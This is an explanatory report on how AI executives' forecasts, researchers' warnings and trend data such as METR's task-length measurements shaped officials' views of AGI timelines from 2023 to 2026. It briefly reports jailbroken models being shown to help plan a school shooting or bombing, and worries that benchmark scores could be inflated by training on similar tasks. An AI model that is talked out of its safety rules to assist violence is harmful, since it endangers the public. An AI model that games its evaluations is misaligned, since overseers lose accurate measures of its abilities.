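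The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July. The plan contains no AGI forecast and uses neither Anthropic's definition nor its date. It does include measures Anthropic had requested, such as government testing of frontier models for national security risks, tighter enforcement of export controls on chips, and faster construction of power supplies. Anthropic welcomed the overlap. But the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, and many people who expected AGI much later, or never, also wanted more power plants and fewer chips in China, so the administration could accept Anthropic's advice while ignoring its timeline. Two weeks later, when GPT-5 came out, the administration's own AI advisers were saying that predictions of imminent AGI were wrong.

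### House staff and jailbroken models, April 2026

By the spring of 2026 the companies' briefings were mostly about hacking. In the same month as the White House meetings about Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that, according to an unnamed committee aide, the briefings covered the new models, their implications for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had given several such briefings to congressional committees that week, and Anthropic described its own as part of regular contact. Neither the aide nor the companies mentioned AGI.

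The same report quotes two members of Congress who were alarmed by a separate session, not by the companies' briefings. The session covered jailbroken models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. Members saw how such a model could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger said that what he had seen after "just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind".

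Within days, members said under their own names that this session had given them new urgency about regulation, which is fairly good evidence that it affected them. Like the officials who tried ChatGPT, Pfluger could judge the answers for himself, though he had to trust whoever chose the examples. His view of a present danger changed. Ogles came closer to a view on timelines when he said that AI was "advancing so rapidly", but he didn't say what it was advancing toward.

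### Three forecasts at Evian

The clearest case of company heads giving timelines directly to heads of government was a working lunch on June 17, 2026, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report, described the forecasts, citing "people familiar with the talks". Sam Altman's remarks also appear in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, an AFP report based on excerpts that OpenAI released.

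| Speaker | What would arrive | When | Implied dates | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not reported | Three to five years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | Sky News, apparently from unnamed people |
| Amodei | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Sky News, in paraphrase |
| Altman | Systems with "astonishing power" | "Another year or two" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Sky News and OpenAI's excerpts |

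Altman and Amodei gave the same dates but forecast very different things. One forecast was for AI that is better than humans at everything, which goes well beyond AGI as this field usually defines it. The other was for AI of "astonishing power", a phrase that has no threshold and that many people would already apply to the models of 2026.

Hassabis and Amodei probably contradicted each other in front of the leaders they were both urging to act. Hassabis's forecast was likely about AGI, which he has usually put at around 2030 in interviews. On that reading, if the first system to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks appears in 2030, Hassabis would be right and Amodei wrong, while Altman could be right regardless. If AI instead surpasses people at everything in early 2028, Amodei would be right and Hassabis at least a year too late, because a system that is better than people at everything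 is also AGI.

Hassabis and Amodei gave different dates for AGI, and the difference affects what governments should do. Hassabis proposed an international body, led by the US and supported by the leading laboratories, that would set technical standards and revise them every quarter. If that body took two years to set up, it would have a year or more to practice before AGI arrived on Hassabis's dates, but on Amodei's it would open after AGI had arrived. Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to the technology and isolate adversaries such as China. Altman preferred broad access once safeguards were in place, and warned that AI's real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power "in the hands of the few". All three said that governments had little time, but that shared message did not convey most of their disagreements.

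Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also attended, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Neither report gives a forecast from any of them. They may have agreed with the other three executives, or given longer timelines that nobody reported.

### What the leaders said in reply

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, agreed that standards were urgent given the pace of progress. "If AI leaders are worried about this, politicians are worried," he said, according to Manthorpe. Few officials have been so open about relying on the companies. He gave the executives' worry as the reason for his own, although his government had an institute that tested the companies' models and could have briefed him on its findings.

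His reply is still weak evidence that he changed his mind. He may have been worried before the lunch, and summit guests are usually polite about what the speakers have just said. He didn't adopt any of the three dates. He spent much of his time on public consent, which he thought governments would lose if they couldn't protect children and free speech while advancing AI.

President Trump told reporters afterward that AI was "going to be the biggest thing ever" and that "we have to be careful with it". Both remarks are compatible with any timeline. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the group had discussed a forum for safety standards, children's safety online and continued access to AI. He didn't mention timelines in the remarks Axios quoted.

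Much of what we know about the lunch therefore comes from anonymous sources. The other sources are OpenAI's excerpts, Trump's press conference and Lehane's account, and none of them contains a forecast of AGI. The forecasts attributed to Hassabis (three to five years) and Amodei (one to two years) may well be accurate, since they fit what both men had said in interviews. But nobody can check the exact words, and what Hassabis was predicting is missing from the reports.

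Altman and Amodei gave a similar warning to the UN Security Council on September 23. The Associated Press reported that they told the council AI could be a risk to everyone. The council's members could accept this warning without forming a view on when AGI would arrive.

### Whether the listeners changed their minds

Senator Richard Blumenthal is the best candidate for an official whose beliefs changed between hearings, because he questioned witnesses on the same subject twice in ten weeks. In May 2023 he read Sam Altman a line from Altman's 2015 essay about extinction, which said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare in the long term". Altman replied at length about jobs, and Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had never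 said what his worst fear was. In July Blumenthal described an AI that could develop a pandemic virus on its own and said it was perhaps a couple of years away.

The two quotations are close to a before-and-after measure of Blumenthal's views, although nobody asked him the same question both times. His views may have changed less than the quotations suggest. At the end of the May hearing he had already said that the dangers of more capable AI might be closer than many people appreciated, and he mentioned private conversations with Altman. Other influences are also hard to rule out. Between the hearings hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction risk, and people in Connecticut had been telling him that AI was scary. Still, Blumenthal probably took the figure of a couple of years from Amodei's testimony and applied it to superhuman AI. Amodei had used nearly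 that figure for biological weapons, and neither professor at the hearing put superhuman AI a couple of years away.

There is less evidence of what the other listeners believed. At a G20 meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia warned against messages based on fear and said that the worst outcome was to be "left behind". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that many of the ministers nodded. Their nods are about as informative as Starmer's reply, but they suggest agreement with the opposite message. Officials seem to agree fairly readily with whichever executive is speaking to them.

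In an interview at the same meeting, Altman asked people to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon. The US government had by then reviewed OpenAI's latest model, Astra, under a voluntary arrangement, so officials had some way to check what the company had already built, but they had only its word about future models.

Altman also said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI after he testified in 2023. Congress did not, but that doesn't show he left senators unconvinced, because Blumenthal and Hawley announced a plan for licensing advanced models that September. The plan never became law.

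## Warnings by researchers in joint statements and testimony

Officials who distrusted the dates executives predicted for AGI could turn to researchers, many of whom had no product to sell. In 2023 researchers warned governments in two joint statements and in sworn testimony to the Senate, but only the testimony gave dates. Presidents and prime ministers quoted the shorter statement, which was a single sentence.

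### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023), in Fortune, counted more than 1,100 initial signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later reached 31,810, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

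The letter contains no forecast of AGI. The closest it comes is the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". To support that claim, the Future of Life Institute cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The best-known protest against the race among AI developers therefore relied partly on the developers' accounts of their own systems. Some signatories, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, ran smaller AI companies, and a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have harmed their businesses less than OpenAI's.

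On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement that asked for much less than the pause letter and committed its signatories to nothing. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. None of them had signed the pause letter, and a pause would have delayed their next models by six months.

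The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The release notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 20 are listed as working for an AI developer. The share among all the hundreds of signatories was probably below 40 percent, because the list begins with the most prominent people, who include heads of companies. Current employers are also a rough guide to independence. Hinton, for example, counts as a professor, though he had left Google only weeks before the statement. Two of the 50 were serving officials: Representative Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

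Someone who expected AGI in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2090 could both have signed the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, separately spoke of "potential catastrophes around the corner", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. But he also compared the warning to those nuclear scientists gave in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb.

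### What leaders did with the statement

Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Two weeks later, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, when asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse, and then about risks that "some would call existential".

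Sunak (2023) set out a clearer position that October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He quoted the statement in full, then said the risk was not something to lose sleep over "right now". He called loss of control the most unlikely of the dangers and said some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act, because the harm would be so serious and because "so many of the biggest developers" had warned of it themselves. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". He knew of the idea before the statement, since his joint text with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already mentioned existential threats.

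António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters on June 12 that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He added, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, that these experts had called AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". This is somewhat stronger than the statement they had signed, since two risks can both be global priorities without being equally large. Guterres described the catastrophe as a future one and worried that it would distract people from the harm that online hatred and lies were already doing, which he stressed by ending four sentences in a row with the word "now".

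Guterres also had contact with developers beyond the statement. OpenAI's chief executive and other experts had recently met his senior managers. Guterres found it interesting that developers were the first to ask for regulation, but said it wasn't clear what some of them meant by it. In July, Guterres (2023) said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed".

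Von der Leyen (2023) came closest to a claim about timing. In her State of the Union speech on September 13, she quoted the statement on extinction risk, then said that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and that this left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She inferred the narrowing window from the speed of progress, not from the risk of extinction. She gave no source for her claim about speed, though Bengio had told the Senate something similar seven weeks earlier. Twenty months after the speech, she forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

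### Whether severity implies nearness

A listener could easily infer from these three leaders' speeches that AGI must be close because it would be so dangerous, though none of them argued this. The inference has some basis, because people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to sign a warning about it.

Suppose half of all AI experts expect AGI within 20 years and half expect it later. If 60 percent of the first group would sign the statement and 30 percent of the second, then two-thirds of the signatories expect AGI within 20 years. An official who learns that an expert has signed should therefore raise her estimate that he expects AGI within 20 years from 50 to 67 percent. These figures are made up, but any plausible ones give a modest change. The signature tells her something about what he believes, but not whether he is right, and expecting AGI within 20 years is a much weaker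 claim than expecting it by 2027.

The inference is also weak because a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and signed both statements, made this point about Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) joked that humanity responded as if aliens had emailed to say they would arrive in 50 years and we had sent an out-of-office reply. If Russell is right, the American committee of 2016 was too quick to conclude from a long timeline that superintelligence should hardly affect current policy.

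### Bengio and Russell before the Senate

Bengio and Russell testified to senators on July 25, 2023, beside Amodei, whose forecast of two to three years was about biological weapons. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said he had once thought human-level AI would plausibly take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it would take between a few years and a couple of decades. He used "human-level AI" to mean systems that match or beat people on most cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than AGI.

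He changed his mind because of ChatGPT and similar chatbots. He wrote that he had not expected so much ability to come from combining their method, which was not scientifically revolutionary, with huge amounts of data and computing power. He still thought some aspects of reasoning were missing, but his own research led him to believe that a breakthrough on them could be close.

Bengio's testimony is better evidence than a bare opinion because he told the senators why his earlier expectation had been wrong. But the senators could use ChatGPT themselves, so he mainly added an expert's interpretation of it. They had no way to check his hunch about the missing pieces. His range, about 2026 to 2043, is also wide enough to be hard to refute.

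Bengio's argument for regulation relied mostly on the early end of his range. He singled out five years as worrying because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare. A senator could accept this argument while believing there was only a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years. The later end of the range tended to be stated less precisely or left out. Bengio wrote "a couple of decades", but in his opening statement he said "a few years or decades". A report in the Press Herald then described researchers who had moved their timelines from decades "to potentially just a few years".

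In December Bengio submitted a second statement, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), to the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". He said that progress was accelerating and recalled that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten.

Russell was more doubtful about the date. He wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously estimated, but he thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it. He thought AI still needed a consistent internal model of the world, a way to build up knowledge as scientists do, and the ability to plan over long periods. He considered it very hard to predict when anyone would find these. He gave LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves after centuries of advances in physics, as an example of work that language models could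 not begin to do.

| Researcher | Earlier estimate | Estimate in mid-2023 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, as reported by Russell and Bengio | 30 to 50 years, or longer | 5 to 20 years | Probably nothing fundamental |
| Bengio | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades | Some aspects of reasoning |
| Russell | None given | None; very hard to predict | Several conceptual breakthroughs |

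Some of Russell's doubts are now out of date. He wrote that language models could not deliberate at length before answering, and seventeen months later OpenAI announced o3, which does roughly that. This doesn't settle whether he was wrong about scaling, because o3 depended on a new training method as well as more computing power.

Senator Richard Blumenthal or his staff had evidently read Russell's testimony, because in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript he repeats its story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told the story to show that a missing idea can turn up overnight, but Blumenthal took it as proof that people can do big things, such as building the bomb or landing on the moon. He then said that "all of you"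 had described an "unimaginably quick" time horizon, although Russell had given none of his own.

Blumenthal next asked about the 2024 election, which he called part of that time horizon. The witnesses answered by discussing deepfakes and disinformation. His framing placed a present danger in the same period as the arrival of superhuman AI, although none of the witnesses had done so.

### Statements and briefings in 2025 and 2026

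In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement's only reference to timing is in its short preamble, which says that leading companies aim to build superintelligence in "the coming decade". Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a permanent ban.

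Three more warnings followed in the summer of 2026. Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Hinton privately briefed members of Congress the same month.

These are different kinds of evidence for an official looking for a date. Employees may have seen unreleased models, but their reports about those models are still grade 4. Readers of a paper can examine and challenge its reasoning. Hinton's briefing left no public transcript, but if he still held the estimate he gave in 2023, he would have told members to expect AGI between 2028 and 2043.

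Congress was divided that month. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with AI companies to a larger role for himself. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself. These disputes were about who should be in charge, so a member could expect AGI in 2028 and still trust the companies to handle it.

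### How much a list of signatures is worth

When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A company benefits when people think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Another objection is that signatures record opinions, and hundreds of people can sincerely hold the same opinion for the same reason.

If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. A reporter told Guterres that 350 people had signed the extinction statement. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the average of 350 forecasters is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. The same would be true of the 31,810 people who signed the pause letter. Some correlation is very likely, because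 the researchers had all been using the same few chatbots and talking to one another about them.

The usual reply is that the signatories had conflicting interests. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei compete for the same customers, while Bengio and Russell were professors who did not depend on those sales. This is a good answer to the charge of marketing, mostly because of the professors. The rivals' agreement counts for less because all three companies benefit if people think AI is powerful. It is a weaker answer to the problem of shared sources, because a professor and an executive can draw the same wrong conclusion from an impressive chatbot.

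The signatories agreed that the risk was severe, but they differed on timelines. Hinton estimated 5 to 20 years, while Russell refused to give a date. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the Turing Award for deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the statement, although Bengio said LeCun also expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades.

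## Trend data on compute, benchmarks and task length

An official who distrusted executives' and professors' opinions about AGI could look instead at measurements of how fast AI was improving. To estimate a date for AGI from these, a forecaster has to choose what to measure, fit a growth rate, decide what value would count as AGI, and assume that growth will continue at that rate until then. The measurements inform only the growth rate, which also depends on which years the forecaster includes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this method in a 2024 essay that called AGI by 2027 plausible, and Ben Buchanan may have done something similar with public trends.

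### Compute

Training compute is the number of operations (FLOP) that chips perform to train a model. Developers rarely publish it, so Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, estimates it for individual models. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers used these estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) to show that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

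Training compute has not grown at a constant rate. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, found that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Had that rate continued to 2025, developers would have used more than a thousand times as much compute as they did. Rising costs could slow growth further. The economists estimated that training Grok 4, a model from July 2025, cost about $490 million, and that such costs were growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate a leading model in 2030 would cost about $39 billion.

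Like the growth rates in Amodei's Senate testimony, compute figures don't show what a model can do. Models tend to perform better as developers add compute and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The economists note that this pattern is an observation and could someday end. Even if it holds, it doesn't show how much compute AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in 2020 by comparing AI training with the computation in a human brain. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what such AI would have to do.

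Officials have used compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already passed that threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to rise from the EU threshold to the US one. The thresholds suggest that officials thought bigger models would be more dangerous, but they don't imply a date for AGI.

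### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure what models can do, but scores cannot exceed 100 percent. The Council of Economic Advisers reported that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 4 to 72 percent between 2023 and 2024. It could not rise that much again the following year. Once models approach 100 percent, researchers write a harder test and begin a new series of scores. They often pick problems that current models get wrong, so scores start low, and some of the later rise may reflect that choice.

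Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many into one number. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this number is harder to interpret. An official can see that the index is rising, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI ability in a unit that laypeople can understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to greatly speed up a program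 that tests trading strategies.

Kwa and colleagues first timed professionals with about five years of experience on average as they did the tasks. They took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Where they had no usable times, they estimated the length. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and scored every attempt as pass or fail.

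Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t* / *h* is 1 and *p* is one half.

Finally, they plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

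A five-hour "time horizon" means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can work unattended for five hours. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

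### From five hours to a month

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update with 228 tasks, gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A work-month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, is about 31 times as long, which is just under five doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 207 days, it would reach a work-month 1,029 days after that release, in September 2028.

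But according to the same update, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If it doubles every 89 days, the five doublings take 442 days and end in February 2027. The table shows how the two dates change with other choices.

| Starting point and threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 207 days each | Date at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes to a work-month | 5.0 | September 2028 | February 2027 |
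| 293 minutes (after METR's March correction) to a work-month | 5.1 | October 2028 | February 2027 |
| Work-month at 80% success, if that horizon is a fifth as long | 7.3 | January 2030 | September 2027 |
| 320 minutes to a work-year of 2,000 hours | 8.6 | September 2030 | December 2027 |

The projected date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting value. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. At the slower rate, starting from anywhere in that interval puts the September 2028 date between January 2028 and March 2029. Switching to the faster rate makes it 19 months earlier.

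There are good arguments for either rate. The longer record covers more models and several changes in how developers train them, while the 89-day figure rests on about two years of data. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending much of their compute on a newer training method. The post still treated the fast rate as a sign that AGI was about three years away. But the slower rate soon proved too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, even after METR corrected its estimates downward in March.

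The threshold is more arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. They wrote that their extrapolation, which centered on mid-2029, was about software tasks and was not a forecast of AGI. Someone could reasonably think AGI requires a horizon of a year, or that no horizon on software tasks would be enough.

### The correction, the 80 percent horizon and the 16-hour limit

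In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an extra term in the formula had made every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) reprinted the series with Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.88 hours. Even a 20 percent cut is only about a third of a doubling, so it delays the projected date for month-long tasks by about two months at the slower doubling rate and one month at the faster rate.

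Other problems with METR's time horizon estimates are larger. When a METR analyst altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. When he left out the tasks METR had published, the horizon fell to about 7 hours. The human times are also rough, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. The analyst found that about a fifth of METR's estimated task lengths were probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

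The 50 percent mark also overstates how useful the models would be as workers, since few employers would accept an assistant who failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. The two horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so requiring more reliability delays the date when models can handle tasks of a given length but doesn't rule it out.

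Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated". A work-month is ten times the 16-hour limit, so if an AI system reached it in February 2027, METR could not measure this with its current tasks. The economic paper *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a work-month and a work-year, but omits models above 16 hours and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

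### How governments used the data

None of the official documents in this table uses trend data to date AGI.

| Document | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Training compute | Threshold for reporting to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training compute | Threshold for presuming systemic risk |
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | Compute, benchmarks, task length | Illustrating the speed of progress |
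| OECD, February 2026 | Expert opinion and its own capability indicators | Scenarios for 2030 |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Compute, task length | Scenarios for 2030 |
| Federal Reserve, July 2026 | Task length | Illustrating the speed of progress |

Some officials have cited steep trends in AI progress, apparently without concluding that AGI is near. The Council of Economic Advisers listed early signs of AI's economic effects, including investment, revenue and METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. But it put AGI outside the scope of its analysis, because AI that could do every human task would bring explosive growth and a very different world. It also cited a March 2025 METR post in judging that AI agents couldn't yet replace even a remote assistant. By the time the Council published, the longest task horizon METR had measured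 was about five times what it had been that March. In April 2026, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* still described AGI as "hypothetical" and current AI as "specialized".

The UK Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with UK AISI and the technology department. The report describes three possible levels of AI in 2030, partly by task length. If progress slows, AI completes software tasks that take an experienced person days. If progress continues, it completes tasks that take a month or longer, and if progress takes off, it pursues goals over any length of time. Even METR's slower growth rate reaches tasks that take a month of work in 2028, so progress on software in the middle scenario is no faster than a simple extrapolation would predict.

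The British paper gives two growth rates that are hard to reconcile. The introduction puts the horizon at 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which works out to a doubling about every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of seven months. From 12 hours, the slower rate leads to about two work-years by the end of 2030, and the faster one to thousands of work-years. Some of the compute figures may also be out of date. According to the paper, computer clusters double in performance every 10 months and could be up to 20 times as powerful as today's by 2028. Since 20-fold growth takes 43 months at that rate, "today" was probably no later than mid-2025.

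The Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its scenarios and wrote that AGI might arrive before 2030 or much later. It advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because AI could transform society well before then. Every page carries a notice that the document is not government policy. Still, by June officials had a common set of scenarios in which AI might outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task within four years. In January, a British minister had apparently told Parliament only that superintelligence was under debate.

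*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), published by the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD thanks Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and a member of UK AISI for their contributions, so its views are not fully independent of the researchers' warnings or the British scenarios.

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's plot helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and Bengio. This is the most direct reported link between trend data and a politician's position, but they don't explain how the plot influenced Sanders. His stated reason for a ban, that people cannot control the technology, doesn't depend on a doubling time.

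### One set of measurements, many citations

METR's estimates are grade 3 evidence. METR chooses the tasks, times people doing them and scores the results. It can pay to use released models, as anyone can, but needs the developer's agreement to test unreleased ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on published tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said it had not, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorization on the tasks behind most of the gain, but METR still had to rely largely on the company's word. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the best models. As of May 2026, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

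Because many bodies cite METR, the trend can look better confirmed than it is. The Council of Economic Advisers and the Government Office for Science quote METR's doubling time, the Federal Reserve reprints its horizons, and *The Customer Is the Builder* fits new lines to them. All four rely on the same measurements. Nguyen and Fithian's work is a more useful check, because they refitted the raw results with their own statistical model and compared how well each model predicted results that had not been used to fit it. But if METR's tasks are unrepresentative or its human completion times are wrong, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates are wrong too.

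UK AISI's measurements of hacking ability are a better second source because they use different tasks from METR's. Epoch's compute data are also separate from METR's, although the Government Office for Science cites research suggesting that growth in compute caused much of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If so, the two trends could slow together.

### Objections to METR's trend

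Some critics think METR has too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025, and argues that a company could raise its score, perhaps by accident, by training on similar topics. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the confidence intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later. Kwa and colleagues answer that the models share the same errors. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon, so the slope is more certain than any single point. This is a good defense of the trend over several years, but a weaker one of the 89-day rate.

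Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model needs little improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. They don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as METR's current ones. If difficulty rises little between 16 and 167 hours, AI would reach the work-month horizon of 167 hours sooner than the trend implies, and if it rises steeply, AI would reach it later.

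The most serious objection to using this trend to date AGI is that nearly all the tasks are in software and related fields, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found that time horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, though their lengths differed greatly between fields. However, Nguyen and Fithian report that the time people need for a task poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it, both in METR's study of video understanding and in later work by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, so a time horizon may not mean much in those fields.

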